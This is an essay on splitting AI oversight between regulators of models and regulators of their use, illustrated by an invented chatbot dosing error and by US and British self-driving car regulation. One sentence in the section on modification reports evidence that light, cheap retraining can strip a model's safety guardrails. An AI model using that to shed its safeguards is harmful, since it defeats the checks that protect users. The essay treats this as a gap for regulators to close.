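# Dividing AI oversight between regulators of the model and regulators of its use

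## Models, systems and users: who can control what

Governments can divide the oversight of artificial intelligence between two kinds of regulator. A model regulator makes rules for the companies that train AI models. A use regulator makes rules for the people and organisations that use AI, usually within one territory or one sector, such as health care or banking. The arrangement has precedents. In the United States, a federal agency sets safety standards for new cars while the states license drivers, and in many countries one body approves medicines while others discipline doctors and pharmacists. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division for AI, and several bills in the US Congress would make another, each with its own legal definitions.

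How well a division like this works depends largely on who knew enough to prevent a given harm and who had the means to do it.

### A wrong dose, traced back

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot how to give methotrexate to a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill. The chatbot recommends a daily dose, the nurse follows its answer, and the patient falls gravely ill. The case is invented, but it could happen with ordinary technology and ordinary carelessness.

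Of everyone involved, the nurse knew the most about the patient but the least about the software. Looking the drug up in a reference book or ringing the pharmacy would have caught the error. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who are meant to judge an AI's suggestions may in time simply approve them, and expect the employer to counter this through training and procedure.

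The hospital is both the employer and the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It chose the chatbot and decided whether staff could use it for doses. It could also have required a second signature for dangerous drugs. But unless a supplier told it, the hospital did not know how often the chatbot confuses one dosing schedule with another.

A software firm built the chatbot. It licensed a model from another company, wrote the standing instructions that the model receives with every question (the "system prompt"), connected a database of drug protocols and added filters to catch bad answers. A few hundred test questions about doses might have shown the firm that its database included cancer protocols, in which methotrexate follows quite different schedules. Firms in this position, as Reed and colleagues observe, are often smaller and less technically capable than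 the companies whose models they adapt, yet they do the tailoring for the setting where harm occurs. (Confusingly, Reed and colleagues call such a firm the "deployer"; the EU AI Act uses the word for an organisation like the hospital.)

The developer, the company that trained the model, is at the far end. It knows the model's general weaknesses and can correct them for every customer at once, but it may never have heard of the hospital. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is normal because other firms can adapt a finished model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer need not know who will adapt it or for what purpose.

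Companies could in principle pass warnings down this chain, but Reed and colleagues give several reasons why they often don't. They keep what they know confidential, or fail to notice that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components from different firms are combined, as when a model that reads protocols loosely is connected to a database that holds the wrong ones. A duty to disclose would not have helped with that last kind, because nobody knew about the risk yet, and finding it required testing the assembled product.

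Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's view that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. By that standard, it would not be fully satisfactory to blame any one of the nurse, the hospital, the software firm or the developer. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated user, here the hospital, and give each supplier a share that reflects what it contributed, knew and could have prevented. This requires information to move in both directions. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that organisations using AI need facts about its development to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report problems to whichever supplier can fix them.

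### Where the model ends

An AI model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models, with an interface and whatever instructions, databases, filters and tools its maker adds. These definitions broadly follow those that Sun, Parker and colleagues proposed in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) because they found existing definitions inadequate.

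The review drew on 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and a manual reading of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", with some double counting. Many official definitions descend from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose own usage has changed. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings. By 2024 it described a model as a core component that makes inferences, though the same document also kept older senses. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system, but EU legislators then drew on its vocabulary for a law that assigns duties according to whether a company provides a model or a system.

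Sun and colleagues count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. The architecture also counts, because the parameters can't function without it. The table applies this test to the hospital's chatbot and adds who would normally control each part.

| Component | Part of the model? | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters ("weights") | Yes | The developer |
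| Small trained add-on that adjusts the weights | Yes | Whoever trained it, possibly the software firm |
| System prompt | No | The software firm |
| Database of drug protocols | No | The software firm or the hospital |
| Setting for how much answers vary | No | Usually the software firm |
| Filters on questions and answers | In some cases | The developer or the software firm |

Filters are hard to classify as part of either the model or the system. Sun and colleagues count a filter with its own trained parameters as part of the model in some cases, but treat output filters as part of the system when discussing EU duties. Industry labels don't settle the matter either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering.

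Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the service built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two makers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that the explicit content came from the model. The court considered what they controlled, including the system prompt and the safety settings, and held them responsible. They have appealed. Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023, when it restricted ChatGPT partly over the personal data used in training. Its order applied to the service, but traces of the data may have remained in the model's parameters. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data.

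Modification is a harder problem. European Commission guidance suggests that a firm may create a new model, and so take on a developer's duties, if it modifies an existing one using a third of the original training computation. But Sun and colleagues cite evidence that light, cheap retraining can remove a model's safety guardrails, and a threshold based on computation would not cover a software firm that did this. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't settle how much change makes a new model, but they insist that some identifiable party must carry each duty, wherever the line falls.

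### Rules for products and rules for conduct

Product regulation governs what a company may make and sell. For example, the law might require the software firm to test its chatbot on dosing questions before selling it. Conduct regulation governs how people and firms behave, including how they use products. One example is a requirement that nurses check high-risk doses with a pharmacist.

Liability applies after someone is hurt, when a court orders whoever is responsible to pay, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful beforehand. Regulators don't have to list every hazard in advance, but victims have to prove a lot. According to Reed and colleagues, responsibility for a failed machine depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took. They cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are not foreseeable unless the system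 is explainable. Many legal systems also have strict liability for defective products, under which the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness.

Which product rules apply often depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker presents in labels, instructions and advertising. Software sold for calculating doses may face medical rules that would not apply if the same software were sold for drafting letters. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because its developer offers it for a very wide range of tasks.

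Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. When an AI is built for one task, such as scoring loan applications, an evaluator knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to measure, so regulators who target it tend to rely on technical properties such as size or training computation, which are easy to define but track actual harms poorly. They write that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and they would regulate uses and impacts instead. Their argument is persuasive for the methotrexate error, where the danger came from the ward and the database as much as from the model. It is less persuasive for a fault in the model's parameters, which can reach every product built on the model and which a hospital regulator cannot repair.

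In the United States, the division between regulators is often also a division between the federal government and the states. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or courts can infer it from one. Preemption can remove a state rule even if no federal rule replaces it.

### How gaps and overlaps arise

A regulatory gap is a risk that no regulator has both the power and the information to address. A regulatory overlap is a matter that two or more regulators have power over. The same product can have both. Brown describes a British tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and includes a voice-recognition model from another company. The medicines and devices regulator assesses the tool's safety, the care regulator inspects the hospital, and the data protection regulator oversees patients' records. None of them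 exists to supervise the company that made the voice model. Brown's scheme relies on model documentation, which regulators can ask to see.

A gap in oversight can last even when several bodies could fill it. The legal scholar William Buzbee explains this with the idea of a "regulatory commons". When a problem is spread across many regulators, no single one is responsible for it, much as nobody looks after a shared pasture. A regulator is unlikely to be blamed for ignoring the problem. If it does act, it can expect little credit and cannot control the others, whose decisions may undo its work. A hospital inspectorate considering rules for language models would face the same incentives.

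Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, study the apparently opposite problem of too many agencies in one field. Congress may divide power among agencies because committees want a role for the agencies they oversee, because it wants several kinds of expertise, or because splitting power between two agencies can be an acceptable compromise when giving it to either alone would not be. Power can also end up divided by accident as statutes accumulate. Research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* found that the average US law delegates to almost three executive agencies.

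Freeman and Rossi are reluctant to call all such overlap redundancy. If the agency in charge of offshore drilling neglects safety, a Coast Guard inspection may still catch the fault. But fifteen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and Congress's auditors found their oversight inconsistent and badly coordinated. Merging agencies does not always solve such problems. Disputes over jurisdiction continued after the Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, treat overlap and coordination as separate dimensions of authority and warn against confusing them. The distinction matters for AI because a clean line between regulators of the model and regulators of its use would remove overlap, but the two would still need each other's information.

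Freeman and Rossi sort the remedies by how strongly they bind agencies. Consultation duties alone vary widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) *may* consult other agencies about registering a pesticide, which adds little to what it could do anyway. When it writes pesticide rules, it must publish any timely written comments from the Agriculture Department along with its own reply. When the federal energy commission licenses a hydropower dam, it can reject other agencies' recommendations only if it finds that they conflict with the law. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste without the EPA's consent. Requiring consent gives the second agency real influence but can cause deadlock.

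Agencies also sign agreements with one another. In 2005 the energy commission arranged to obtain futures-trading data from the commodities regulator. A health regulator might want a similar arrangement with a regulator of AI models. Such agreements are quick to write, but courts generally cannot enforce them. Nine agencies signed one in 2006 to speed up permits for power lines on federal land, but applicants kept applying to one agency after another, and the agencies had to negotiate a replacement in 2009.

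Joint rules are more visible than agreements, and courts can enforce them more readily. A central coordinator can also push reluctant agencies to coordinate. It may be a White House office or a body such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010 to watch for risks across the financial system. Freeman and Rossi are most hopeful about coordination by the president. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, cautions that Congress may blur accountability to the president when it imposes coordination by statute.

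### Four questions for each case

Cars, medicines, loans and AI models differ in most respects, so a comparison between them needs fixed points. Four questions supply them.

1. Who holds the power? An order to the hospital can take the chatbot off its wards. Only an order that binds the developer can change the model for everyone else.
2. Who holds the information? In the methotrexate case the developer has the model's test results, the software firm knows how it assembled the product, and the hospital sees the patients.
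3. What passes between them? This covers warnings on the way down and reports of harm on the way back, including whether anyone has a duty to send them and how quickly.
4. What happens when the product changes what the user does? Rules for nurses assume that a nurse decides. Reed and colleagues describe "agentic" AI, to which a person gives a goal and which then chooses and carries out the steps itself. If the next version of the chatbot sends its own orders to the pharmacy, the nurse no longer settles the dose, and legislators have to decide whether the nurse's old duties pass to the hospital, to the software firm or to the developer.

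## Cars in the United States: federal rules for vehicles, state rules for drivers

Federal rules have required seat belts in new American cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. The states, unlike any federal agency, could fine drivers for not buckling up. In 1984 New York passed the first law requiring adults to wear a belt, most other states followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear one.

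The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 put the federal government in charge of regulating vehicles and left the regulation of drivers to the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has handled the federal work since 1970 and writes safety standards for brakes, lamps, roofs and other parts. Manufacturers run their own tests and certify that their cars meet the standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it checks some models afterwards.

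If a car has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must recall it and repair it free of charge, even if the car meets every federal standard. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. The states license drivers, register cars, write traffic law and pay the police who enforce it.

There is a good case for this arrangement. A factory can't sensibly build a different braking system for every state, and cars routinely cross state lines. But roads and weather vary from place to place, and a federal agency would be badly placed to set the speed limit outside a particular school or to test more than 200 million drivers. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966. Better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving deserve some of the credit, so the decline can't prove that this division was the best one available, but the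 division didn't stop driving from becoming much safer.

### When a jury sets the standard

Under the 1966 act's preemption clause, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state may have its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one (Duke University, 2021). Under the act's savings clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law that judges develop through lawsuits (FindLaw, *Relationship to other laws*).

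These clauses are in tension. If a jury finds a carmaker negligent for selling a car without an airbag, every other carmaker has a strong reason to fit airbags, much as if the state legislature had required them.

That was the problem in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), and it arose because people weren't wearing their seat belts. In 1984 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, ordered makers to phase in restraints that work without any action by the occupant, such as airbags or self-fastening belts, and let them choose which kind to install. The department, which regulated the cars, also promised to drop the requirement if the states, which regulated the drivers, passed adequate seat-belt laws covering two-thirds of the population.

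Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in 1992 and sued Honda because the car had seat belts but no driver's airbag. TLPJ, a public-interest law firm, argued in a brief that Congress had known about such lawsuits in 1966 and had deliberately dealt with them in the savings clause. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Honda. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda. It agreed that the preemption clause did not itself cover the lawsuit, but held that the savings clause did not protect a claim that conflicted with federal policy. The Department of Transportation had wanted several kinds of restraint introduced gradually, and a legal duty to install airbags immediately would have defeated that plan.

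The Court limited this reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt. Federal rules let makers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat, so Mazda argued that *Geier* protected its choice. All eight justices who took part rejected that argument and let the family sue. The department had allowed lap belts there largely because it doubted that lap-and-shoulder belts were worth their cost, and it had no wider policy that depended on makers having the choice.

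After these two cases, a maker that wants protection from state lawsuits has to show both that the federal regulator left an option open and why. That defense is harder to make for driving software, because NHTSA has no standard for how well a car must drive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment, over a fatal 2019 crash. The driver was using the company's Autopilot software and reaching for his dropped phone. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on him and one-third on Tesla.

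### Autopilot and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Engineers class it as "Level 2" automation, which means a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. To a state trooper, that person is the driver and is responsible for a crash. In 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles, NHTSA began investigating whether the car was also at fault.

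NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports on an analysis of 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was to blame, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, there was a frontal collision that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

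NHTSA concluded that Autopilot took over so much of the driving, and checked so weakly whether the driver was watching, that misuse was foreseeable. An agency concerned only with drivers might have blamed the 211 crashes on inattention. On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars that had the system. The remedy was new software with stronger warnings, which Tesla could send to the cars remotely.

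NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another the same day to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and reports that the agency's preliminary tests also raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problem but did not include them in the recall.

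By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure is weaker evidence of success than it would be for a faulty brake hose, because this remedy works only if drivers then pay attention.

Federal bodies still differ in how they describe such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reported in March 2026 on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the board blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, but also recommended that NHTSA regulate the systems. These positions are consistent because a car's design can make it easier for a driver to be careless, though a police report has a box only for the driver's carelessness.

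### Traffic offences as evidence of a defect

Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles junctions and traffic lights. Tesla classes it as Level 2 as well, so the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering about 2.9 million cars, into traffic violations by FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most, the car drove through a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In some, the car stopped at a red light and then set off before the light changed.

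The inquiry covers both the software's mistakes and the driver's ability to supervise it. A driver whose car is waiting at a red light has little reason to keep a foot ready at the brake, and some people complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. If the software acts too suddenly for an attentive driver to intervene, state law holds that driver responsible for something they could not control.

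Local police helped to establish the pattern. Several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA's work with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority indicated that the problem might be repeatable. An officer at a single crash would probably see a driver who ran a red light, and it took reports from several cars to suggest that the software was responsible. Tesla has since taken action at the Joppa intersection.

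In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect partly as responding to signals, signs and lane markings in ways that may violate traffic law, so state driving law has become part of the test for a federal product defect. For every crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of what the software perceived, planned and told the driver. Tesla said it needed more time because of the volume of data, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of the answer to April 13, 2026.

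The same logic applies more strongly to driverless cars. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that driverless taxis from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The district had footage from its bus cameras. It asked Waymo to keep the cars away at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo declined. Waymo recalled the software in December, having already updated its cars. But according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents that NHTSA later examined occurred after the company said it had finished the repair. The agency opened its review of the repair in November 2026. It had also received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, supported by three links to videos, according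 to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

Outsiders have trouble following any of this because NHTSA, which has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021, lets them keep some details confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026) used federal filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but so much was redacted that the writers questioned what the public could learn from the filings. A state deciding whether to allow a company's cars on its roads would want the redacted details too.

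### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and, as it would after a minor collision, began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

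Cruise answered to three regulators. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had permitted it to run cars without drivers, the California Public Utilities Commission had permitted it to charge passengers, and NHTSA required it to report crashes.

Staff at Cruise knew about the dragging by the morning of October 3, according to a law firm that the company later hired to investigate. That day they telephoned the utilities commission and described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They also met NHTSA and the DMV by video and played footage. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained that it had played all of the footage. The law firm thought a bad internet connection had probably disrupted the playback, and found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video instead of telling officials about the dragging. The company's first written reports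 to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

The DMV found out from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete video, and received it on October 13. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on October 16, and the utilities commission got the video on October 19. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The same day, the commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, although California's orders had no force in Texas or Arizona. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software.

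| Body | What it could do to Cruise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Take driverless cars off California's roads | Suspended the permits 22 days after the crash |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Stop the taxi service in California and impose fines | Suspended the permit; $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Demand reports, order a national recall and seek civil penalties | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 |
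| Federal prosecutors | Bring criminal charges over a false report | $500,000 fine in November 2024, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

The law firm did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive regulators. But in the later agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was little for a company losing billions a year. Losing permission to operate did the company far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The state therefore had the stronger and faster sanction, but it could not have ordered a software change in Houston or Phoenix, where a car with the same fault could have dragged someone else. The state and federal powers were both useful, but both were nearly wasted because each regulator relied on the company for its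 facts. An exchange between two agencies corrected this, and it worked better than any of the formal reports.

San Francisco had even less influence. The state commission voted in August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo expand, although the city's fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way. In 2026, after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage, the city took its complaints to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

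### Nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and found nobody inside to cite. At the time, state law let officers ticket only human drivers for moving violations. A law that took effect in July 2026 allows officers to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The law also requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line and to move their cars when emergency officials tell them to clear an area.

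The notice carries no fine of its own, and critics of the law have called it toothless. It is useful because it informs the DMV, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit. That probably suits driverless cars better than an ordinary ticket would. Fines and penalty points are meant to make individuals drive more carefully or, if that fails, to take them off the road. A fleet running the same software is more like a single driver in thousands of places, so an offence by one car may show what all of them would do. Texas instead treats the owner of the automated system as the operator under traffic law, while Britain has designed a new legal scheme that moves many of the driver's duties to a company.

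California has also used its power to license car makers and dealers. In 2022 the state's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A state law that took effect in 2023 separately prohibits names that would make a reasonable person think a partly automated car can drive itself. In late 2025 an administrative judge sided with the DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and said it would suspend sales unless Tesla corrected its marketing within 60 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced it would not impose the suspension.

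NHTSA's staff had made a similar complaint about the name when they closed the Autopilot investigation, but the recall did not change it. The state dealt with a source of driver overconfidence that the federal recall had missed, but it took more than three years, and the name stayed in use during that time.

### Washington in 2026

Many federal standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA spent much of 2026 removing that assumption. For cars without manual controls, it proposed dropping the requirement for windscreen wipers, because nobody inside has to see the road. It also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in these cars while keeping the same stopping distances. Covington quotes the agency as saying that whether software brakes appropriately in a given situation is "an independent question". The traditional standard measures how well the brakes work when someone applies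 them. Deciding when to apply them was always the driver's job, so the states regulated it.

Companies can also ask for exemptions. On July 30 NHTSA allowed Zoox, which builds robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years. Tesla's Cybercab also lacks those controls, but instead of seeking an exemption, Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit on September 3, the day the first Cybercabs began commercial service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply. Self-certification is weak here when the product is new, because the maker interprets the rules first and the regulator checks that interpretation with the cars already on the road.

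The agency has also begun developing the missing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The need for them was clear by July, when NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. NHTSA set no performance standard in the letter and asked developers to bring their own solutions to a meeting.

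In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to regulate automated passenger cars and would override state or local rules that prohibit them. A separate transport bill, which a House committee approved in May, would create federal safety rules for automated trucks and let the federal trucking regulator override state laws it found stricter than its own rules. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged that a federal law on driverless passenger cars was unlikely to pass in the current session, partly because neither party had settled its position on jobs or state power. Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a narrower bill that would require emergency hotlines and let officials keep driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. San Francisco's mayor, police chief and fire chief support it.

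The Department of Transportation has been inconsistent about how much to leave to the states. In July Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law, to avoid a "patchwork". Yet the national strategy he released on September 3 leaves licensing, registration and traffic enforcement with the states (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). The strategy calls the federal and state roles "increasingly complementary" because a traffic violation may also be evidence of a defect. For trucks, Heavy Duty Trucking reports, the department would encourage states to make their operating rules more consistent and would not override them. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are still writing their own rules, amid public wariness and some litigation.

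Software may make that variety easier to handle than the industry suggests. Fifty different braking requirements would be very hard for a factory to meet, but fifty sets of traffic rules are closer to a data problem, and human drivers already cope with them when they cross a state line. The department is working on machine-readable traffic rules. If that succeeds, one national version of the software could follow local law wherever the car went, and the old argument for uniform vehicles on local roads would still largely hold. It would not fix cars that have the right rule but fail to follow it, like the one that drives past the school bus.

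NHTSA's planned standard looks necessary for that, but it could unsettle the division between federal and state rules even if Congress does nothing. Under the 1966 preemption clause, when a federal standard is in effect, any state standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical to it. No federal standard yet covers driving ability, which is a large part of why California can set its own conditions for driverless cars. Once one does, a company could argue that some of California's permit conditions are invalid, and California could answer that it is licensing a driver, as states always have. The courts have had little reason to decide which would be right.

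## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: moving the driver's duties to a company

Britain's national government regulates most aspects of both cars and driving, so it had no dispute like California's with the federal government. But British law still treated the two separately, with officials approving a car's design and the police and courts dealing with its driver. Two UN working parties divide the international rules in much the same way.

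In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission explained why driving software doesn't fit the division between design tests for vehicles and traffic law for drivers. The software is equipment in the car, but it also determines how the car behaves in traffic, which design tests had left to the driver. Traffic law can punish a driver for passing a red light, but this makes little sense if software was driving and the manufacturer had said there was no need to watch the road.

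The Law Commissions, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, spent more than three years on the problem. Parliament adopted most of their proposals in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland. The Act moves responsibility for the driving itself from a person to a company. It also gives one minister, the Secretary of State for Transport, the power to approve self-driving cars and to penalise companies whose cars break traffic law.

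### The company, the user and the operator

The Act's main provisions apply only to cars that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling them or watching in case they need to intervene. Tesla's Autopilot needs a watchful driver, so a British driver who used it would remain responsible. A car can meet the standard in some conditions but not others, so it might qualify on motorways but not in towns.

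Technical approval lets a company sell a car. Before the car may drive itself, the government must also authorise its self-driving features and specify where and when each may operate. American makers, by contrast, certify their own cars.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers for how it drives. This could be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the car up to standard for as long as the authorisation lasts. This continuing duty matters because traffic rules change. The Highway Code changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019, so a car that obeyed every rule when it left the factory could later break some of them.

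If the car needs someone in the driving seat, that person becomes the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. They are immune from offences that arise from how the car drives. *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022) gives dangerous driving, speeding and running a red light as examples. The user must still be fit and qualified to drive, insure the car, secure its load and report accidents. They also commit an offence if they let the car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state.

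A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, an organisation that detects and deals with problems during the journey. The Law Commissions expected the operator's staff to work mostly in remote control rooms, responding to alerts, and wanted licence applicants to explain how they would combat boredom and inattention among those staff. The Act allows one company to be both the operator and the self-driving entity, as a robotaxi firm might want, or two companies to divide the work.

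### Handing control back

A car may issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for an alert that the user-in-charge must take over, for instance when the car is about to leave the motorway. Users, including those with disabilities, must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. If the user does not respond in time, the car must give another alert and deal safely with the situation, perhaps by stopping.

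The user loses immunity when the time runs out, whether or not they have taken control. But they keep it if the offence happened because the car failed to cope safely with the lack of a response. A user who takes over is not liable for a problem the car created, provided they then drive as well as one could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

The handover from the car to the person is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Someone who has been reading emails needs time to understand what is happening on the road, and the Act leaves it to later rules to set how many seconds they get. But the scheme does not depend on constant attention, as Autopilot does. The Law Commissions concluded that users should not have to respond to anything except a clear demand to take over. They also wanted signals that people could feel as well as hear, since about 11 million people in the UK have hearing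 loss.

Immunity is also difficult to prove. A user must show that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out, and much of the evidence will be in the car's records. When the Law Commissions reported, UN rules for automated lane-keeping required cars to record the time of each transition demand, but not the car's location. The Law Commissions recommended recording the location too, because insurers need to know whether a car was at the scene.

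### One red light, before and after

Suppose a car in self-driving mode goes through a red light at an empty junction, and a police camera films it.

Without the Act, if an automated car disobeyed a traffic signal, the police would treat the person in the driving seat as the driver, and that person could be prosecuted. The manufacturer would have committed no traffic offence. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which handles recalls, could look for a defect, but it would learn little from one driver's fine.

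Under the Act, officials would first establish whether the government had authorised the car and whether the self-driving feature was on. If both are true, the car has committed a "traffic infraction", which is something that would have been an offence, or incurred a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The user-in-charge is immune. The Secretary of State can order the company to make a repeat less likely, to pay a penalty and, if other road users were affected, to compensate them. After a single infraction, the Secretary of State can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which may cover every car of that type.

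| Situation | Who answers for the red light | To whom | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Act | The driver | Police and courts | Road Traffic Act 1988, section 36 |
| Car driving itself with a user-in-charge | The self-driving entity | Secretary of State | 2024 Act, sections 34–36 (orders and penalties) and section 8 (suspension or withdrawal) |
| User missed a transition demand and the time ran out | The user, unless the car failed to cope safely; possibly the company too | Police and courts for the user; Secretary of State for the company | 1988 Act, section 36, because section 48 of the 2024 Act ends the immunity; the company faces the powers in the row above |
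| No user-in-charge, and the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the whole cause | The operator | Secretary of State | 2024 Act, sections 34–36 |

If the car had hit someone, a 2018 law would generally have required the insurer to pay the victim. The insurer could then have reclaimed the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Law Commissions judged that law "good enough for now".

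The new arrangement puts pressure on the company that can fix the fault in every car. The Act also solves the problem police faced in San Bruno, where they found nobody to ticket. British officers will be able to give directions to the car's equipment and, once ministers have made the required rules, seize a car if necessary to prevent danger or identify the company responsible.

### How safe is "careful and competent"?

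The Act requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a car is safe enough. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall.

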